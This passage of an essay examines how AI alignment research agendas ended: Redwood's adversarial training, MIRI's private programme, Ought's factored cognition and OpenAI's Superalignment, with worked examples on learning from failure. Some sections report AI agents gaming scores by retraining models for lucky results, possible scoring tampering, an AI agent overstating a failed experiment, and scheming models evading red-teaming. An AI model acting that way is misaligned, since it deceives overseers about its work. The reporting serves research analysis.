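These explanations are plausible, but Ziegler called them "informed speculation", and the team did not rerun the project to test them. When a reader asked why not, he answered that a rerun would have meant starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks that a computer can check automatically.

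Critics argued in 2023 that the failure was unsurprising, because hundreds of machine-learning researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial attacks, with little success. A researcher replied that judging Redwood this way would make any ambitious research programme look bad, especially early on. Both points seem right. An attempt can be reasonable despite a long record of failure if success would be valuable enough. But that record makes Redwood's own mistakes a less convincing explanation for its failure, since many other teams also failed and presumably did not all make the same mistakes.

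### What two readers would conclude

Suppose two people each think there is a 30% chance that adversarial training, done well, can make a system extremely reliable. The first reads only the announcement and takes it as a success. If such a report is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, her probability rises to 46%.

The second also reads the follow-up and concludes that the project fell well short. He thinks a first attempt with a small model and several mistakes would fall short 95% of the time if the approach cannot work, and 80% of the time even if it can. His probability that the approach can work therefore falls only slightly, to 27%. He has learned that the project did not succeed as it had appeared to, but he has learned little about whether the approach can work.

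He could also overreact. If he gave the follow-up as much weight as a reported failure in the earlier example of 100 researcher-years, his probability would drop to 9% and he might abandon a workable agenda. Ziegler's statement that the team had not shown a negative result helps prevent this kind of false negative.

Both readers are above the 20% threshold from that example, so they would stay with adversarial training. The correction matters more to someone who starts at 15% and works on the fallback. The announcement alone would raise her probability to 26%, and she would switch to adversarial training. After both the announcement and the follow-up, she would be at 13% and would stay on the fallback. If she directs all 100 researcher-years, switching would replace a fallback worth 200 with work worth about 129 in expectation, so the correction saves about 71. If she directs only 30 of them,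 it saves about 21, and it saves nothing on effort directed by people who never see it.

### Who saw the correction

Corrections can easily reach fewer people than the claims they correct, because they come later and often appear somewhere else. Redwood's correction did fairly well. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, the follow-up had a score of 143 and the announcement 142. The gap was wider on the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for specialists, whose *Adversarial Training* list shows 65 points and 15 comments for the announcement, and 57 points and 7 comments for the follow-up. Scores are only a rough guide to readership, and they don't show how many people read both posts.

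The note at the top of the announcement probably helped, because it stayed with the text. BlueDot Impact's *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training*, an audio version made for a course, begins with the note. BlueDot Impact also recorded the follow-up. The project reached a wider audience through the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, whose post *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* quotes some of the absurd prose in which characters die, so its readers at least saw what the failures looked like.

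The conference paper conveys the negative result least clearly. Its abstract accurately states that adversarial training significantly increased robustness to the attacks used in training, but doesn't mention the follow-up. An appendix to the final version describes a blatant failure that one researcher found after about an hour, but someone who reads only the abstract will get roughly the impression that Redwood regretted giving.

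Oliver Habryka later reviewed the follow-up for LessWrong. He praised the team for admitting that it had overstated its results, and thought it had not made a similar error since. Another reader worried that the follow-up was too harsh on the team's achievements.

### Robustness since 2022

The classifier is tiny by the standards of 2026, and larger models understand stories much better. Even in 2022, a reader found that GPT-3 recognised the death in Thomas's example when asked to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because he had written the example to fool a different model. The important question is how easily someone can find a failure by attacking the new model directly.

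By that standard, the problem remains. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's near-chance results for prompt-injection classifiers are a recent example. Attackers also have better tools than Redwood's contractors did. A 2026 interview with Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson on Latent Space, an AI engineering podcast, covered AI systems that break models better than people can, and why a first major breach through prompt injection may be inevitable. Both guests are from Gray Swan, which sells protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger.

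Buck Shlegeris, who also co-wrote the paper, later published a post on the AI Alignment Forum titled "Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that models aren't scheming". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and a scheming model is one that hides its real aims from its developers. If he is right, then even if a project like Redwood's was run well and nobody could find a failure, it would leave some doubt about a model that could recognise that it was being tested.

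## MIRI's undisclosed research programme

In December 2020, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, announced that its largest research effort of the past few years had mostly failed. Unlike Redwood, which described its classifier in enough detail for readers to argue about what had gone wrong, MIRI did not describe the technical work or explain where it had gone wrong.

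### What MIRI set out to do

From 2013, MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how a system should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. In 2017 it added projects that relied much more on programming. These grew out of ideas that Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had developed with Benya Fallenstein and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares described the projects in general terms in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018).

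The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. Soares wanted a method that people could understand and align from the start. It didn't have to be faster or more efficient than gradient descent, but it had to be about as widely applicable. MIRI also hoped to make parts of an AI system's reasoning transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet reproduced in a computer environment. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians.

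Soares judged progress by what he called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He compared it to how mathematicians learned to reason about infinity. He admitted that for the time being the evidence was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Even an outsider with full access to the research might therefore have found it hard to tell whether the programme was succeeding. Soares was optimistic, and wrote that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon".

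### Why the research was private

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually for an expected safety benefit.

Soares's main worry was that an insight into how to align AI might also help people make it more powerful. He thought MIRI should publish its discoveries as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower bound on every result so that a programmer knows how large the error could be. This makes calculations safer but not faster. Publishing might do harm if the discoveries were like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to how researchers discovered the methods that can. Soares thought it very hard to know in advance which kind a given insight would be, and a group that waits can still publish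 later.

He also reported that researchers who worried about this risk were avoiding whole areas of thought, possibly including the most important ones. Participants said they could think more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. This is only self-report, but it is a reason for secrecy even if every idea turns out to be harmless, because secrecy lets researchers develop an idea before assessing its danger.

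Finally, Soares thought outsiders would gain little from unfinished work. He compared it to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were much less useful to other scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later derived from them. People who read MIRI's earlier papers often misunderstood why it had done the research, so he doubted that more papers would help.

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback and raise money, would help other groups less, and would have to put effort into keeping secrets. He conceded that it would also lose chances to collaborate with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems. His list covers drawbacks during the research but omits what other researchers would lose if the research failed and they could not find out why.

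### "Largely failed"

At the end of 2019, MIRI said it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that senior staff had become more pessimistic. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flaw in the theory.

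These explanations have very different implications for anyone else in the field:

- If MIRI carried out the work badly, another team might succeed with the same ideas.
- If the domain is very difficult, the ideas may be right but need much more time, and other approaches in the same domain will probably be slow too.
- If the theory is wrong, extra time won't help, but approaches that don't depend on the theory are no less promising than before.

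MIRI ended the programme partly because Soares thought the field had to solve alignment before somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities or better. A slow project might therefore be worth dropping even if it would eventually succeed. Suppose one approach has a 50% chance of working but needs 15 years, and there is a 20% chance that the field has that long. Its chance of succeeding in time is 10%. Another approach has only a 20% chance of working but needs five years. If there is an 80% chance that the field has five years, this approach has a 16% chance of succeeding in time. A group that switches for this reason may still think the approach it is leaving is more likely to be correct.

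Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and thought somebody might rescue the projects by finding mistakes in how MIRI had approached them. Some staff tried this, others moved to different experiments, and others left because MIRI was giving up the work that suited them best.

MIRI announced that it had failed and was moving on, which is a weaker claim than saying the approach cannot work. Researchers can easily slip from the first claim to the second. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an AI research agent whose early attempts to build a detector failed. The agent then argued that no such detector could exist and wrote this up as a negative result. The experiment required it to produce a paper, which may have encouraged the overstatement. Soares avoided this mistake by listing three explanations and saying that he couldn't choose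 between them.

MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, up from a forecast of $6.8 million, and attributed most of the increase to relocating staff and taking precautions during the pandemic. It reported support that year of $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It also announced a $563,000 award from the fund, but it is unclear whether the $903,000 includes this. Although the 2017 directions were MIRI's largest focus, these figures do not show what the failed programme cost, because the same budget paid for many other projects, including Scott Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames (a way of modelling agents) and Vanessa Kosoy's on infra-Bayesianism (a theory of reasoning when none of one's hypotheses may be true).

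### From research to policy

MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and writing up its general views on AI risk. It continued to support the 2017 research on a smaller scale. Its agent foundations team stayed the same size, so the 2020 announcement did not end that team's work.

In 2023 MIRI turned to public communication and said that technical research was "no longer our top priority" (MIRI, 2023). Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the decision the following January in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. It thought such an agreement was unlikely, but more likely than finding a technical solution in time (MIRI, 2024).

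Bourgon recounts the failure of the 2017 programme as part of MIRI's history, but he doesn't list it among the developments that led to the change. The developments he lists are that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some staff had expected, that the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted, and that prominent AI scientists had begun to warn about it. He also writes that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution soon enough. The failure presumably contributed to this, since he includes MIRI among the researchers who he says had made little progress compared with what was needed. But he also thought most of the field was working on the wrong problems, and in 2020 MIRI's research leaders were already pessimistic about most of the alternatives. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, likewise attributes the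 change to pessimism about solving alignment in time and greater hope for international agreements.

The failure explains why MIRI was looking for a new strategy in 2021 and 2022, but the public reaction to AI in 2023 better explains which one it chose. The later change may therefore not be a second sign, independent of the 2020 announcement, that technical research doesn't work.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the change and said so in the update. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and wanted more technical work that could support safety standards. A reader objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find original approaches to alignment, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. The reader compared them to physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken belief about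 absolute rest. This is a good reason not to treat the field's record as proof that the problem is hopeless.

MIRI kept a small amount of alignment research going, which a member of its communications team described as "much less than before" in a reply to Roko (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum. Admitting failure did not ruin MIRI financially. It ran its first fundraiser in six years in 2025, and by June 2026 new support had roughly tripled its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). However, those donors were supporting a different strategy, so their support is weak evidence of how funders would treat a group that wanted to continue its failed research.

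### When a failure should not move anyone

In the earlier example of 100 researcher-years, where Agenda A had a 0.3 chance of being feasible, the imperfect test showed failure in 90% of infeasible cases and 20% of feasible ones. The 20% seems too low for a new research programme at a single organisation, which could easily fail even if its idea is workable, so suppose the rate is 60% instead.

1. The chance of a reported failure is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81.
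2. After a reported failure, the posterior probability that A is feasible is 0.18 / 0.81, or about 0.22.
3. A is then worth about 2.2 units per researcher-year, against 2 for the fallback, so nobody should move.
4. If there is no reported failure, the posterior rises to about 0.63, and again nobody should move.

The report therefore has no value, and people who switched to the fallback after hearing of the failure would lose about 22 units in expectation.

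More generally, let *f* be the probability that a feasible approach produces a reported failure. If the field always moves after such a report, it gains 200 when A is infeasible, which happens with probability 0.63, and loses 800 when A is feasible, which happens with probability 0.3*f*. The value of the report is therefore

V = 0.63 × 200 − 0.3*f* × 800 = 126 − 240*f*

as long as this is positive. When it is negative, the field should ignore the report, which is then worth 0.

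| Chance that a feasible approach produces a reported failure | Probability that A is feasible after the report | Yield of A per researcher-year | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 126 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.9 | 78 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 1.6 | 30 |
| 52.5% | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0 |

Every additional 10 percentage points of doubt about execution removes 24 units of value, until nothing is left at 52.5%.

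Publishing the details of a failed project can restore some of this value. Suppose teams run three projects in seven well and the other four badly. A well-run project has the error rates of the original test, while a badly run project fails 90% of the time even if its approach is feasible. A feasible approach therefore fails 60% of the time overall, so someone who hears only that a project failed should stay on A. But someone who can see how the team worked should leave A if the failed project was well run, and ignore the failure if it wasn't. Being able to tell the difference is worth 3/7 × 78, or about 33 units.

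In MIRI's case it might have been worth less, because Soares knew the details and still couldn't say whether poor execution was to blame. Outsiders might have recognised a familiar obstacle that MIRI had missed, or they might have been as uncertain as he was.

The scope of MIRI's result is also hard to determine. A researcher with a new idea for replacing gradient descent knows that MIRI worked in the same area for about three years and largely gave up, but not whether it tried that particular idea. The result probably had little direct effect outside MIRI, since few people could have been building on research they had never seen, and most of the effort it redirected was MIRI's own.

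Outsiders did learn something about MIRI's judgement. In 2018 its leaders expected the research to last, but about two years later the two most senior leaders had lost most of their hope in it. MIRI had asked donors and job applicants to take the programme's promise largely on trust, so the leaders' loss of hope is a reason to trust similar assurances about other private research less, whether they come from MIRI or anyone else.

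### A bad approach or a hard problem

Economists have studied the kind of problem Soares faced in telling a flawed theory from a difficult domain. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who wants to solve a problem as soon as possible and can pay to think of new approaches. Flawed approaches never succeed, while valid ones succeed at a random time, which tends to be sooner if the problem is easy. The person sees only that no approach has succeeded yet.

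If a researcher knows how hard the problem is, she should work on each approach for a fixed time and then drop it for good. If she doesn't know, she should sometimes return to an approach she dropped. When a second approach also fails, the problem looks harder, so the first failure is weaker evidence that the first approach was flawed.

In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds on average twice per unit of time if the problem is easy and once if it is hard. An immediate solution is worth 1, and thinking of a new approach subtracts 0.1. The best plan is to spend 1.06 units of time on each of the first two approaches. Bayes' rule gives the following figures.

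| | At the start | After the first approach fails | After the second also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is hard | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Chance that the first approach is valid | 75% | 41% | 43% |
| Expected success rate if she works on the first approach | 1.125 | 0.518 | 0.516 |
| Expected success rate if she works on a new approach | 1.125 | 1.050 | 0.981 |

The first approach is now more likely to be valid than when she dropped it, but its expected success rate has fallen very slightly because a valid approach takes longer to succeed on a hard problem. She returns to it because the prospects of a new approach have fallen much further, and thinking of one would take effort. She divides her time between the two old approaches from 2.12 to 2.25, and if neither succeeds, she makes the effort to think of a third.

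If other attempts at alignment also stall, it may become rational to try MIRI's 2017 ideas again, unless somebody has proved that they cannot work. Wu's solver also keeps track of how much effort each approach has received. MIRI's staff could do the same for the 2017 programme, but anyone else who wanted to revisit it would have to start again without knowing what had already failed.

Wu's model cannot settle whether MIRI was right to stop. The solver in the model never carries out a good idea badly, so the model leaves out the first of Soares's three explanations. The solver also prefers early success but has no fixed deadline. Wu cites a model by Carnehl and Schneider (2023) in which a deadline can make a person return to her first approach, because she might not find a new one in time. A deadline is therefore not always a reason to move on, and Soares's argument depends on MIRI having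 a good chance of finding something faster.

It also matters whether a hard problem is slow to solve or may be impossible. Wu's solver never stops trying new approaches to a slow problem, however many have failed, but she eventually stops looking for new ones if the problem may be impossible. Bourgon argued for turning to policy because alignment researchers would probably be too slow, and he hoped that an international agreement would give them more time. Even somebody who thinks alignment can be solved could change priorities for that reason.

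### Secrecy after the failure

Several of Soares's reasons for secrecy applied mainly during the research. Once a project has ended, its researchers no longer need privacy to think freely about it, and nobody has to interrupt promising work to explain it. Writing a report would still take time, which MIRI wanted to spend on finding a better plan.

Publishing research from a failed alignment project can still be dangerous if it helps people build more powerful AI. An idea that is useless for alignment may be useful for something else, and some of MIRI's staff thought the theory might yet be right. If publishing the details were worth 33 units, as in the example above, even a 1% chance of causing more than 3,300 units of harm would make it a mistake. An outsider who hasn't seen the research has little basis for saying that the risk was lower than this.

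But Soares accepted in 2018 that the danger of publishing matters less if AGI is close, because new theoretical insights would then have little time to influence how people build it. In a late 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was nine years until AGI. By Soares's reasoning, publishing was therefore less risky than if AGI were many decades away, although other researchers would also have less time to benefit.

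MIRI could also have disclosed how many people worked on each direction, which milestones they missed, and whether they kept running into the same obstacle or a different one each time. These facts would probably reveal little about how to build a more powerful system, and they can help outsiders distinguish bad execution from a bad idea. If even that seemed too risky, MIRI could have shared the details with another closed safety group, an option Soares had mentioned in 2018.

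## Agendas that ended without a stated finding

MIRI said that its programme had largely failed. Other agendas end without such a statement, and outsiders have to work out from stray comments and staff lists whether the approach failed or the researchers simply went elsewhere. This happened with the factored cognition experiments at Ought, a small research non-profit, and with OpenAI's Superalignment team. Both groups published results along the way, but neither ever said whether the idea it was working on could succeed.

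### Splitting up the thinking

Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer a hard question by dividing the thinking into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who doesn't know the overall question (Ought, July 2018). Iterated amplification depends on the same kind of division. Ought tested the idea on people, without any AI systems.

In a December update, Ought (2018) described two kinds of experiment. In one, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar places met online for an hour and mostly tried to answer reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each person saw one small part of the problem, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or break it into further questions for others. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least an hour or two, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought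 the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

The other experiment, Relay, let people divide the work however they liked. Each participant spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, then left notes for the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four of them.

Participants solved only four of the 40 puzzles, but they spent about 47 hours in total, or 70 minutes per puzzle, and 15 of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, and strangers passed bugs on to each other. Ought didn't report how many puzzles the same people would have solved by working alone for 70 minutes, so nobody can say how much of the failure came from splitting the work. Some of the work did split well. In the discussion under *Solving math problems by relay*, a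 write-up of the experiment, somebody recalled that one puzzle needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a person could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

Ought called all of this work exploratory and said its aim so far was to learn how to run such experiments. When pressed for a view, it said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

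In March 2019, Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and began asking them to check an expert's answer, a change it explained in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019). The largest experiment it published, in Ought (2020), worked like this:

1. An expert read a whole Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false.
2. The expert argued for the claim, true or false, by giving subclaims that supported it and quotes that supported each subclaim.
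3. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step.
5. The claim passed only if every step passed.

Ought ran the same claims with no argument at all and with quotes but no subclaims, to see whether more structure helped.

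| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are optimistic, because Ought chose the pass mark and how to combine judgements separately for each row, after seeing the data. With other settings, accuracy in the last row fell as low as 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought also said that its results didn't show whether the last two rows really differed. That comparison matters most for factored cognition, which relies on further splitting to make harder questions answerable.

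Some of the errors came from the splitting. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. A reader of the whole review could see that they were immature adults (one was a college graduate), but the evidence was scattered and the other expert couldn't fit it into a short quote. Ought thought it could fix this by letting experts explain their objections in their own words. It also proposed better checks on the claims and larger trees of subclaims, but said it had not tried any of these changes.

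Larger trees might have led judges to reject even more true claims. Ought hoped that trees five levels deep would eventually let people judge claims about whole collections of books. Its two-level trees had 4.2 steps on average, and a five-level tree with the same rate of branching would have about 150. The judges accepted 42% of true claims, about what one would expect if each sound step passed 81% of the time, independently of the others. At that rate, practically no true claim would pass all 150 steps. For half of them to pass, each step would have to pass 99.5% of the time. Steps in a bigger tree might be simpler and so easier to judge, and Ought could have dropped the rule that one bad step was enough to reject a claim, but the judging would still have had to become far more reliable.

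### Why Ought moved on

Owain_Evans (2020) shared the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. In the only comment, Wei Dai pointed out that the experiments didn't seem very conclusive and that Ought had talked about doing more but had published no further updates. He asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment methods of this kind, but nobody replied there.

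Ought's list of its posts shows the film-review experiment followed by news of $3.8 million in donations, then a new focus on forecasting, then Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers.

Ought gave an explanation in August 2022, two and a half years after the experiment, while taking questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. One question was why it was building a product instead of working directly on alignment. Andreas Stuhlmüller, one of the researchers on the film-review experiment, replied that choosing a task for the early experiments had been about as hard as choosing a method. When an experiment failed, the team couldn't tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have been a better test. The findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". He said a product would supply real tasks and so give the team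 a better idea of which research was likely to be useful.

Ought explained why it had changed course, but only when answering a question about something else. Its explanation concerns the experiments and does not settle whether factored cognition works. It is still useful to another team, which would know to worry about the choice of task before recruiting participants.

Whether the agenda ended is also debatable. Ought described Elicit as an implementation of factored cognition. For example, the system could break the question of whether a medical trial was double-blind into successively narrower ones, such as whether the participants were blinded, whether there was a placebo, and which paragraphs mention placebos, until a small model only had to answer a question about one paragraph. According to MapQuest, whose directory entry was generated from Ought's website, Elicit later became an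 independent public benefit corporation and raised $9 million.

A successful Elicit would show that splitting helps with questions like that one, which divide easily into parts. The film reviews were hard because their meaning was spread over the whole text, and user satisfaction with a literature-search tool is little evidence of whether people can split that kind of reasoning. Stuhlmüller seems to have kept the question open. In another comment, he asked how much the negative results on debate were due to giving judges so little context, and how much to design choices that researchers could change.

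### Superalignment's ten months

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within four years. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a huge scale to do much of the remaining research.

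Its best-known result is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), published that December. People will have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and nobody can yet run that experiment, so the team had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples (with plenty of mistakes), and trained a large model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the large one recovered:

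(student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The strong ceiling is how well the large model does when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

Ordinary training recovered roughly half the gap on language tasks when GPT-4 was the student and a GPT-2-level model was the supervisor. Training the student to favor its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. The weakest result came on the task closest to how developers align chatbots, which was learning which chatbot answers people prefer. Ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there. The team also warned that the experiment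 could make the problem look easier than it is, because human mistakes might be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4.

In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, which disbanded the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike said publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that the company had put products ahead of safety. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI, and made no such complaint. *Fortune* soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the computing power it was promised.

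None of these reasons concerns whether the plan could work. The team had published findings, some of them discouraging, but it broke up ten months into a four-year programme without a conclusion about the programme as a whole. The original deadline of July 2027 has not yet arrived.

### Four explanations for an ending

A research agenda may stop because the approach failed, because it lost funding or staff, or because the organisation's priorities changed. It may also seem to have stopped when the work has continued under another name. Only a failed approach is a negative result, but an outsider who sees a team disappear can easily mistake the other cases for one.

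| Explanation | Ought's factored cognition experiments | OpenAI's Superalignment team |
|---|---|---|
| The approach failed | Results were weak and brittle, but Ought expected better designs to improve them | Weak supervision worked on some tasks and poorly on others; nobody announced that the plan had failed |
| Money or staff went | Unlikely, since donors gave millions in the same period | Both leaders left, and Leike said computing power was short |
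| Priorities changed | Yes, towards a product that would supply realistic tasks | Yes, according to Leike |
| The work continued under another name | Partly, in Elicit | Partly, in other OpenAI groups and at Anthropic |

The evidence about Ought's funding is fairly good. Besides the $3.8 million in donations, *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a grant of $1,593,333 from Open Philanthropy, which considered factored cognition relevant to alignment. Some of the money may have arrived because Ought had new plans, but Ought clearly could have paid for more experiments.

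An agenda can end for several reasons at once, and one can cause another. Ought changed its priorities partly because its experiments were hard to interpret. If the judges had sorted true claims from false ones almost perfectly, Ought would probably have continued, so its decision to stop is slight evidence against factored cognition. The evidence is only slight because the experiments were better suited to showing that the idea worked than that it didn't. A group that solved very hard problems piece by piece would have been strong evidence for the idea, but a group that failed might only have needed more people, practice or time.

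The end of Superalignment is even weaker evidence about whether its approach was workable, because a dispute over computing power and priorities could break up a team either way. OpenAI might have been more generous to a team with spectacular results, but ten months is a short time to produce them, and the published experiment was a reasonable start.

Researchers also take an agenda with them when they leave, and work on Superalignment's approach continued elsewhere within months of the team's end. In its 2025 shallow review of the field, Arb Research found no named successor to the team at OpenAI and no public alignment agenda there. But it lists Leike among the researchers at Anthropic, which he joined soon after resigning, and still lists the use of weak models to supervise strong ones as an active line of research.

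### Automated alignment researchers in 2026

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme, partly tested whether AI systems could do useful alignment research. Someone might have concluded in 2024, from the team's collapse, that they would not do so any time soon. The study cites Leike and Sutskever's announcement in its opening lines, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner also co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper.

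The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and following instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. For each, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could read each other's results and build on them.

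The score resembles the one in the weak-to-strong experiment. On each benchmark it is the share of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect result:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, banned them from copying answers from stronger models, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

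The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in open-ended conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. It is more telling that the agents performed about the same in 30 runs that started with a human idea as in 30 that didn't.

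The word "mitigate" in the title is accurate, because the full system closed about 23% to 29% of the gap in comparisons on sycophancy, leaving most of the problem. The check on general abilities could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. It therefore passed all ten winning methods, even though their scores on a test of following instructions fell, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't certify that they are unchanged.

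A monitor and a second review confirmed that the agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, usually by retraining the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid being caught, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

Another experiment came closer to Superalignment's plan, because the model being aligned was slightly more capable than the one doing the research. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already received some training aimed at alignment.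 Sonnet also chose among its solutions using the same audit that produced the 65% score.

### How much of the earlier goal this reaches

The study is good evidence that AI systems can do one kind of alignment research well and cheaply, at roughly $4 an hour in computing costs, compared with the $150 an hour the human researchers were paid. Anyone who took the end of Superalignment as a sign that AI systems couldn't do this research would have been wrong, and the mistake would have been serious if it had led them to turn down such work.

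But the OpenAI team was worried about systems whose behaviour people can't judge. Chen and colleagues picked problems with public benchmarks because they could use these to test whether a fix had worked without relying on fallible human judgement. They say that their results may not extend to tasks like scalable oversight, and that agents have nothing to improve against when a new kind of misbehaviour has no benchmark yet. AI agents have done worse on open-ended questions, as in the 2026 study mentioned in connection with MIRI.

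The hardest part of the 2023 Superalignment plan is about as uncertain as it was when the team broke up. The easier part has succeeded, but the agents of 2026 run on models that didn't exist in 2024, so this success doesn't show that the team would have met its deadline. It does show that a team's breakup can be a poor guide to where its idea will stand two years later.

### Keeping a list of what didn't pan out

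Arb Research tries to record the endings of research agendas, which would make them easier to learn from. Its review for 2025, the third in a yearly series, covers roughly 70 agendas with about 800 links, and the editors say they also track things that didn't work out. They moved agendas with no public output that year to a separate list near the end, and inactive ones to a "Graveyard". In most cases, they first asked the people involved whether the review was missing anything.

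The three entries in the Graveyard for 2025 are a project called Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation, half of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, and the science of evaluations. The last entry includes a pointer to work that may be an exception. A separate list contains eight efforts without public output, including Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI.

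Neither list gives a reason, so a reader can't tell whether an agenda in the Graveyard was refuted, ran out of money or lost its staff to something more promising. Three entries beside some 70 live agendas would be a very low failure rate for speculative research, so most failures must be somewhere else. Some fall outside the review's period, from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025. Ought's experiments and MIRI's 2017 programme, for example, had stopped years before.

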